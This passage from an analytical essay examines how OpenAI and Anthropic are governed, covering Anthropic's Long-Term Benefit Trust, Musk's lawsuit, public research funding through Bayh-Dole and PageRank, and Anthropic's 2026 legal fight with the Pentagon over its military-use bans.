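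Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she also thought that directors who sit on both boards find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works because the company has to publish so little.

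The terms may not last either. If investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to go public, Fried told Fortune (2026), it would be no surprise for the company to ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. The attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and a company about to raise tens of billions of dollars in their state can make a strong case. But in 2025 these officials got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control when the company and its investors wanted something else.

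### Musk's suit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he brought a private lawsuit to enforce its original purpose, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for the public and had used charitable donations to enrich themselves and Microsoft.

A jury found against Musk on May 18, 2026, as Fortune reported. OpenAI's October 2025 structure stayed in place, and the two attorneys general remained the main outsiders with power to enforce it.

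Musk was an awkward defender of OpenAI's mission, because he owned a competitor. In February 2025 he had also led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and OpenAI's board refused the offer. But a donor with less money and less personal hostility would probably not have got a case like this to trial. A charity's small donors and its intended beneficiaries (here, all of humanity) usually can't sue over how it is run, so if the attorneys general stop pursuing the matter, there may be nobody else who can challenge it.

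### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI and left before it fired Altman. That weekend, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that Israel told them it couldn't.

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. In late October 2026 there were four, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists:

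- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, and who joined in October 2026.

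The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders are likely to pick people who agree with them, which could either preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five, but none of the current four made their career in AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

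The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders choose the other three through their Class F share. The Class T share has no other use, pays nothing and never expires. The Trust held many more Class T shares until September 17, when Anthropic merged every thousand into one.

The Trust gained these seats slowly. It elected one director out of five in December 2023 and reached a majority only on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that this was well before September 2027, the deadline by which Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority. Kingston nonetheless judged that the Trust only "kinda" elects a majority, and Mowshowitz found that more complicated rules apply to one of its seats. The fourth seat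 is decisive because a trust sure of only three votes out of seven could not carry a decision against the other directors.

Suppose that Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees thought it too dangerous. They could not order the company to stop. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Nor could they dismiss Amodei, as an Anthropic spokesperson said as early as 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They would have to work through the board:

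1. The trustees advise the company and make their objection known.
2. They ask the four Class T directors to block the release. These directors owe their duties to the company, so they may listen to the trustees and still disagree.
3. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others.
4. The new majority can then order the company to hold the model back, or dismiss Amodei as chief executive.

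Each step takes time, and a release might take only days. It isn't clear that the board would make the decision, because Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that management must defer to it on releases. The OpenAI Foundation's committee needs fewer steps because it can halt a release itself.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Under Nasdaq's rules, the Trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some normal requirements, including that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. As a side effect, a trust meant to limit the founders has let one of them help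 choose board candidates.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was less sure than Israel that the company was safe from an OpenAI-style crisis. When TheWrap asked whether one could happen there, she said, "Yes, I think we could." Trustees can elect directors who dismiss a founder, and Anthropic's staff could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Because the trustees have to act through directors, a sudden firing is less likely, but the founders also have more time to organise against one.

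### Who can overrule the trustees

Before Anthropic listed, a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, but Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch because it let investors end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

Anthropic at first kept details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust secret, including the voting percentages needed to change it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, argued that the company had no good reason to hide the percentages unless they made the Trust look weak, and suggested letting an auditor read the agreement. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that the company's charter, which the writer had obtained from the State of Delaware, set a voting threshold for changing the Trust. The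 writer found nothing worse than expected and considered that mildly good news, but was still worried. One fear at the time was that Amazon and Google, with their large stakes, could together get most of the way to a supermajority.

The listing seems to have moved the power to overrule the Trust from investors to founders and staff. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees' Class E shares give them a say over certain protections, and each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google have few ordinary votes, so they have lost much of the influence that critics feared.

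The trustees can therefore still be overridden, but probably not through the investors' version that Fried and Reiter described in May 2026. It is less certain whether outside shareholders still have to consent to a change. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus gives Class T conditions for amendment separate from the founders' 50.1%.

When investors could overrule the trustees, the trustees had to worry about costing shareholders too much money. If founders and staff hold that power, trustees can safely annoy investors as long as the founders support them, but they are vulnerable when they oppose the founders, which is when a check on the founders would be most useful. The founders would still need the support of employees who have given up a lot of their own wealth and may care about the mission as much as the trustees do. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to bring back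 their chief executive, whereas Anthropic's staff could help defend theirs with votes.

The Trust should become stronger as the founders leave. The employees' Class E shares expire along with the founders' Class F share, while Class T continues, so the trustees would still choose most of the board, and the founders and staff could no longer overrule them. Anthropic also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. They would then have a loose duty to balance interests, with nobody above them to enforce it.

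### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Critics have mostly said that guardians do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, focuses on employees who receive much of their pay in shares. According to Fried and Reiter, it argues that these "superstakeholders" will care more about profit than about the social mission, and that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. This fits well with the events of November 2023, when the threat that defeated OpenAI's board came from people whose shares were about to be worth a lot of money.

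Roberto Tallarita argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that companies that need so much cash will struggle to tame the profit motive, however creative their governance is. Gad Weiss points to investors who can use staged payments to make safety a lower priority, and to founders so valuable that nobody dares to oppose them. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir think directors without shareholders or money behind them have "largely symbolic" influence.

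Fried and Reiter accept that motivating trustees is also a problem. A company can measure profits and pay managers for raising them, but it can't measure how much its AI benefits humanity. It therefore has no good way to reward trustees for protecting that benefit, and trustees lose nothing if they fail to act.

One reply is that guardians may influence companies without ever using their powers. A chief executive who expects the committee to object may fix a model before the committee sees it. This could well be true, but it is very hard to check from outside, because a committee that would never object to anything would look the same. A better reply is that OpenAI's directors did use their powers in 2023, against the wishes of almost everyone with money in the company.

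Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody but themselves. Guardians may harm investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They found only three companies whose guardians can override investors and whose missions clashed sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

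When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity" to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They thought sales there conflicted with the social mission.

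Several US states sold their Unilever investments, other people boycotted Unilever's products, and the two sides went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the fight, and the company lost billions of dollars of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there, so the directors had helped to make permanent the sales they had tried to stop. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

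Fried and Reiter say the firing at OpenAI nearly wiped out investors and may have made the company less safe, because the directors who wanted more caution lost their seats and researchers such as Sutskever and Murati later left to start competitors. They think the kill switch makes a repeat less likely at Anthropic, since trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid going too far, but such trustees are also more likely to do too little. This argument depends on investors holding the switch, so it is weaker if the listing gave it to the founders and employees.

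The paper's evidence is thin because it covers only three companies. Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for two decades before the dispute with Unilever. Unilever had other troubles in the same period, including a failed bid in January 2022 for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business that investors strongly disliked, so the ice cream dispute can't account for all the lost value. Murati signed the letter calling for OpenAI's directors to resign and stayed at the company for another ten months, so it is hard to blame her departure on Altman's firing. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

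## Public research funding: what it built and what control it bought

Taxpayers in several countries paid for much of the early research behind today's AI but got almost no say over the companies that later used it. Directors and trustees, by contrast, can restrain the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies' charters give them that power.

### How a grant reaches a company

A public agency usually pays a university, where a professor spends the money on students, staff and equipment. Companies can then read the published papers, license the patents, or hire the people who did the work. Only patents let anyone attach lasting conditions, because a patent's owner can stop others from using the invention for a fixed period. Nobody needs permission to use an idea from a paper, and graduates can work for whichever company they like.

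In the US, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money and license them to companies. The act covers a lot of research. Federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in the 2023 fiscal year, and universities got about $42 billion of it, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by the federal government's auditor, GAO.

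In return, the government keeps a free, permanent licence to use the invention for its own benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. It also keeps the right to "march in", which means forcing the owner to share the patent.

### March-in rights

An agency marches in by ordering the patent's owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. It must first show that its own money led to the invention, and then that at least one of four conditions holds:

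1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and isn't expected to within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need.
3. They are not meeting federal rules that require public use.
4. A company with exclusive rights has broken its agreement to manufacture in the US, or never made one and has no waiver.

No agency has ever used its march-in rights. GAO counted about a dozen petitions since 1980, mostly about the price of drugs and other medical technology, and agencies declined all of them. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that can cost $178,000 a year without insurance and had three patents from federally funded research at the University of California. The health department refused in March 2023 because the drug was widely available and the procedure would use up much of the patents' remaining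 life.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. About 91% of the nearly 52,000 public comments supported it. Every university that commented opposed it, and opponents warned that companies would find it harder to attract investment for licensed inventions. Two years later NIST still had no date for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree.

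Several people told GAO that march-in rights are valuable even though nobody uses them, because fear of them pushes patent owners to turn inventions into products. But founders of AI companies rarely need pressure to commercialise faster.

The Trump administration tried another use of the law in August 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused Harvard of breaching the terms of its federal research funding. He said the department had begun a march-in process that could let the government license the university's patents or take them over, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The right to march in belongs to the agency that paid for the research, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from the health department, so Commerce itself could probably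 have used it on only a few of the patents. Six months later, GAO still recorded no use of the power.

The government can threaten Harvard because Harvard needs new grants every year. It can't put the same pressure on a company that licensed a patent years ago and now pays for its own research.

### PageRank and Stanford

Google's search engine is the clearest case of a federal grant leading to a company that now builds frontier AI. In 1994 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) led a digital libraries programme, and Stanford won one of the first six awards. The Association of American Universities' *Investments in Basic Research Today* puts the grant at $4.5 million. According to NSF's *On the Origins of Google* (2004), the grant supported Larry Page as a graduate student and paid for some of the equipment on which he and Sergey Brin built their prototype, while Brin had a separate NSF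 fellowship.

Nobody had planned this. Stanford's 1994 proposal did not mention the internet, according to Stanford Magazine's *Net Assets*. Page became interested in the web as a collection of documents and developed PageRank, a way to rank them in which a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Stanford owned the invention and applied for a patent in January 1998. The patent document, Page's *Method for node ranking in a linked database*, acknowledges the NSF grant and includes the sentence "The Government has certain rights in the invention."

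Stanford's licensing office first tried to license the patent to existing internet companies. None would pay the $1 million asking price, although the software company Novell reportedly offered half, according to Stanford Magazine's *Starting Up*. Page and Brin then started their own company, and Stanford licensed the patent to it in December 1998.

Google and Stanford's *Amended and Restated License Agreement* (2003) shows what control Stanford kept. Google had exclusive rights for internet search until September 2011. In return, it paid Stanford a yearly royalty and gave it shares, some of which Stanford passed on to Page and Brin as the inventors. The licence was subject to the Bayh-Dole Act, including the duty to manufacture substantially in the US, which a search engine can easily meet. Google owned every improvement it made.

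Stanford could license the patent to other companies if Google missed certain development targets, and could end Google's licence if it broke the terms and didn't fix the breach within 30 days. In 1998 this was a real threat, because the company had little else. But as long as Google met the targets and kept to the terms, Stanford had no way to object to how it ran the business. Stanford's hold also weakened as Google added its own software.

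Stanford made $336 million from its 1.8 million Google shares, about 75 times the NSF grant. It sold about a tenth of them for $15.7 million when Google listed in August 2004 and the rest early in 2005, according to Krieger's *Stanford Earns $336 Million Off Google Stock*. The income made PageRank by far the most lucrative invention Stanford had licensed, according to the Stanford Office of Technology Licensing's *35 Years of Technologies That Made a Difference* (2005).

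Stanford got almost no votes from its Google shares, which were well under 1% of the company. Universities also tend to sell early. Krieger explains that a university that profits from a company's stock might discourage its researchers from developing competing technology. Stanford's president at the time, John Hennessy, sat on Google's board, but Page and Brin controlled most of the votes, and Hennessy would not vote on matters that concerned the university.

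The NSF, which had funded the early work, got a free licence but no shares. It also had no realistic grounds to use its march-in rights, since Google had put the invention to use and offered search to the public for free. The patent expired in 2018. By then, profits from search had paid for much of Google's AI research and for its purchase of DeepMind.

### Neural networks before companies wanted them

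Every frontier model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. For decades most computer scientists thought the approach would fail, and public agencies funded some of the few who disagreed.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the NSF and the US Office of Naval Research funded projects by Jay McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. The NSF also supported John Hopfield's work, including a 1982 paper on networks that can store and recall patterns. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, a method that adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to an error. Frontier companies still use back-propagation to train their models.

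Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from a Canadian government research council and from CIFAR, a research charity funded mostly by governments. In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural networks (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme cost about $10 million over ten years. Mel Silverman, who recommended it, had trained as a physician and did not share computer scientists' low opinion of neural networks.

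Early members included Yann LeCun, who later led AI research at Meta. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began competing to hire people with their skills. Hinton started working half-time at Google in March 2013 (Hinton, 2015, *Curriculum Vitae*). Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

Canada's public funders got no shares or say in these companies, because they had paid for research and the people doing it. Canada did get a strong group of researchers, and in 2017 it started a national AI strategy with institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. This benefited the economy but gave Canada no control over anyone who had left.

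Companies and a private charity also paid for some of this work. From 1998 to 2001 Hinton ran a London research unit funded by the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. LeCun developed neural networks for reading handwriting at AT&T's Bell Labs in the late 1980s and 1990s. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Nvidia first developed its graphics chips for video games. Public funders mainly kept neural network research going when it was unpopular, and companies later paid to scale it up, which made it useful.

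### How much private invention depends on public research

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the successes. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Fleming, Greene and colleagues examined every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it directly cited a patent or scientific paper that did.

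The proportion of patents that relied on federally supported research peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. The number of these patents doubled from 22,647 in 2008 to 45,220 in 2017. Startups relied on federal research more than other companies did. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of patents belonging to venture-backed companies cited federally supported research, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. Fleming and colleagues suggest that young companies can't afford much research of their own.

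Corporate patents that cite federally supported patents also seem to be more important. On average, they received 3.39 more citations over the next five years than similar corporate patents that didn't cite federally supported ones. The comparison matched patents by technology, number of inventors and date, so a few fast-growing fields can't explain the gap.

*Public Money, Private Innovation* (Naked Capitalism, 2025), a repost of a column by economists, uses a narrower measure, looking only at patents that public money paid for directly and that private owners hold, the kind Bayh-Dole encourages. They make up 2% of US patents since 1950 but account for around 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth. The 20% is a share of those fluctuations, not of total growth.

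Neither study shows what would have happened without the public money. A company might have made the same discovery a little later, and Fleming and colleagues say they can't estimate this. Their method also misses inventions companies keep as trade secrets or protect by copyright. AI companies protect their models largely in these ways, so patent counts could substantially understate how much they have benefited from public research. Patent counts also leave out the people trained through public research, who were probably its most valuable contribution to AI companies.

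### Whether the state should get a return and a say

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for a public return in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argued that governments do more than correct market failures and often take the biggest risks, years before venture capitalists arrive. Her examples include Google's search algorithm and the technologies inside the iPhone. In her view, taxpayers then bear the losses while private investors collect most of the gains. She proposed that the state could keep a share of patents, take equity, or make loans that companies repay if they succeed. She has also argued for conditions on public support, such as requiring companies to reinvest their profits.

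Critics reply that governments fund basic research so that everyone can use it. A company that pays for a discovery will try to keep it from rivals, so companies do too little basic research, and society gains most when the results spread widely. Conditions on the funding would work against that purpose. On this view, taxpayers already get their return through better products, jobs and taxes. Mazzucato answers that large technology companies have been very good at avoiding tax.

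From 1989 the US National Institutes of Health required companies that developed drugs with its scientists to charge a reasonable price. In 1995 its director, Harold Varmus, dropped the requirement, saying that it had driven companies away without benefiting the public. The number of agreements with companies rose afterwards, although part of the increase came from a new kind of agreement for sharing research materials. A similar requirement would probably drive frontier AI companies away even more easily, because they can pay for their own research.

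Critics also say that Mazzucato credits officials with results they did not foresee. The Stanford grant supports this criticism, since the proposal had nothing to do with web search. PageRank may not have needed public money either. Page's patent describes an earlier search engine that also used links between pages, created at a private company, IDD Information Services, by Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu. However, the fact that nobody foresaw the result is also a reason for the state to take a small stake in everything it funds, as venture capitalists do.

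Stanford's experience suggests what such a policy would earn. By August 2014 only three of its roughly 10,000 inventions had been big winners, according to the Stanford Office of Technology Licensing's *OTL overview*. Equity had brought in $393 million, of which $336 million came from Google. That $336 million would have covered about three weeks of the NSF's 2005 budget. If Stanford had kept its 1.8 million Google shares, share splits would since have turned them into 72 million, worth $21.6 billion at $300 each.

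Lutnick, who is on the political right, argued in September 2025 that the government should get half the benefit from university patents it had paid for. His proposal would take money from universities rather than from the companies that use their research.

Earning a return on publicly funded research would not necessarily give the government control over the companies that use it, though. Small stakes in thousands of companies would earn money but carry few votes, and founders with supervoting shares could outvote even a large stake. Conditions in the original grant could bind a company even if the government owned no shares. But an agency would have to write them before anyone knew which project would matter, and they would apply mainly to patents. In 1986, for example, nobody could have written a condition that would bind every company that now uses back-propagation.

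### What public money can influence now

Public funders had a lot of influence over AI when they paid for almost all of it, but companies now spend far more. The US government's budget for AI research outside defence was $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software. Cummings (2026), writing for the company, reports in *$242 Billion for AI Startups. Budget Cuts for AI Researchers* that venture investors put $242 billion into AI companies in the first three months of 2026, or about $3.3 billion every 30 hours.

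| Money | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal AI research outside defence | $3.3 billion | 2025 fiscal year |
| US federal basic and applied research in all fields | $102 billion | 2023 fiscal year |
| Anthropic's computing costs | $9.8 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's funding round | $122 billion | First quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet's planned AI spending | $205 billion | 2026 |

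Much of the money in the company figures pays for data centres that serve customers rather than for research. Even so, Alphabet planned to spend about twice as much on AI in one year as the US government recently spent on basic and applied research in all fields combined.

US research budgets have also been under pressure. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF by 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while keeping its AI research funding at about the same level. Congress refused most of the cut and approved about $8.75 billion. According to Cummings, NIH applicants had a 17% chance of winning a competitive grant in April 2026, the lowest in nearly thirty years. These cuts have little direct effect on today's frontier companies, but they reduce the supply of new ideas and trained people for everyone and make it harder for academics to study AI without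 a company's help.

Academics also lack computing power. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a shared National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic spent about $430 million on computing every four days in the third quarter of 2026. The NSF started a smaller pilot in January 2024, partly with chips, cloud credits and model access donated by companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These donations are useful, but companies can stop giving them, and they make public researchers depend on some of the companies they might want to examine critically.

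Europe has spent more on public supercomputers. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 that year. European "AI factories" give researchers and startups time on public supercomputers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Private investors would pay much of the cost.

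Some European public funding comes with enforceable conditions. Under Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, grant agreements can let the Commission object if a company transfers or exclusively licenses its results to a buyer outside the participating countries. The European Innovation Council also takes minority stakes in startups, which is close to what Mazzucato wanted. These rules could matter a lot to a young European company that a large US company wants to buy. They do not affect Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX or DeepSeek, whose founders don't rely on these programmes.

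In China the state provides a larger part of the money. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that AI investment there could reach 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion coming from governments. Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek without state research grants, but like other Chinese founders he could hire graduates of public universities. Several provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, but not for those that use Nvidia's. This can change a founder's choice of hardware, much as Amazon's and Google's financing does at Anthropic.

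## Governments as customers, regulators and owners

A company that pays for its own research can ignore grant agencies more easily than it can ignore a government that buys its models, decides whether it may sell them, or owns its shares. The United States has used each of these forms of influence on technology companies since 2025, and China was using them years earlier.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

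American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

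These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic delivered the model, and the Pentagon or one of its contractors ran it, so the company couldn't see what users asked for and had no technical way to stop them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI.

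Amodei objected to surveillance, arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a use could be legal and still do great harm. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not set limits on the armed forces beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also complained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier answering such calls, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond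 its usage policy.

### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the designation implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government needs its product.

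Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the military, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and a company whose shares they owned and whose models they hosted.

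This made the dispute much more dangerous for Anthropic than losing the contract would have been. At its full value, the agreement brought in about $25 million a quarter, which was 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and probably well under 1% at the time of the dispute. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In resource dependence theory, the Pentagon's own purchases weren't an important resource for Anthropic, so Hegseth tried to withhold other customers' purchases.

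Government lawyers later took a narrower position. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that the designation would not stop them from writing military software with Claude under a general licence.

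The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on March 3. In a four-page memo justifying the decision, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The next morning he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It has won in California and, so far, lost in Washington.

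In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company, mainly because Anthropic had criticised the government in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The law behind the designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, and it gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

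Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reported that the department was still removing it and expected to finish by September 30.

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, which builds restrictions into Claude, would build in more. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic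 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not disagree with the California ruling, because the definition in this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while other federal agencies can still buy it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

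Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the customer, roughly the outcome Amodei had offered. The Washington ruling could matter more to other founders than the California one. Nearly every company trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon can treat that training as a security risk even when the company has good motives.

### OpenAI's contract

Altman announced a Pentagon agreement for OpenAI on February 27, the day the government cut off Anthropic. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms.

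| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | Any lawful use except the two bans | "All lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing law |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or a contractor | OpenAI, through the cloud only |
| How the company can enforce its limits | By contract | By contract, its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance |
| Result by December 2026 | Designation upheld in one court and struck down in another | Agreement announced, with additional terms in March |

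OpenAI's contract bars the military from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". The clause has no effect where none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says later changes can't weaken the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The passage OpenAI published gives a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the general reference to law and policy.

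Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance misleading at best. Two days after publishing the terms, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) complained that outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for what the contract achieved.

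However, OpenAI got more power to enforce the limits than Anthropic ever had. It runs the models itself and can update its filters while the military is using them. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of having much the same power, so the memo is hard to believe as an account of what worried the Pentagon. The companies differed more over who defines the limits. OpenAI accepted the limits set by law and kept the technical means to check compliance. Anthropic insisted on defining the limits itself but couldn't check compliance.

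### Conviction or legal form

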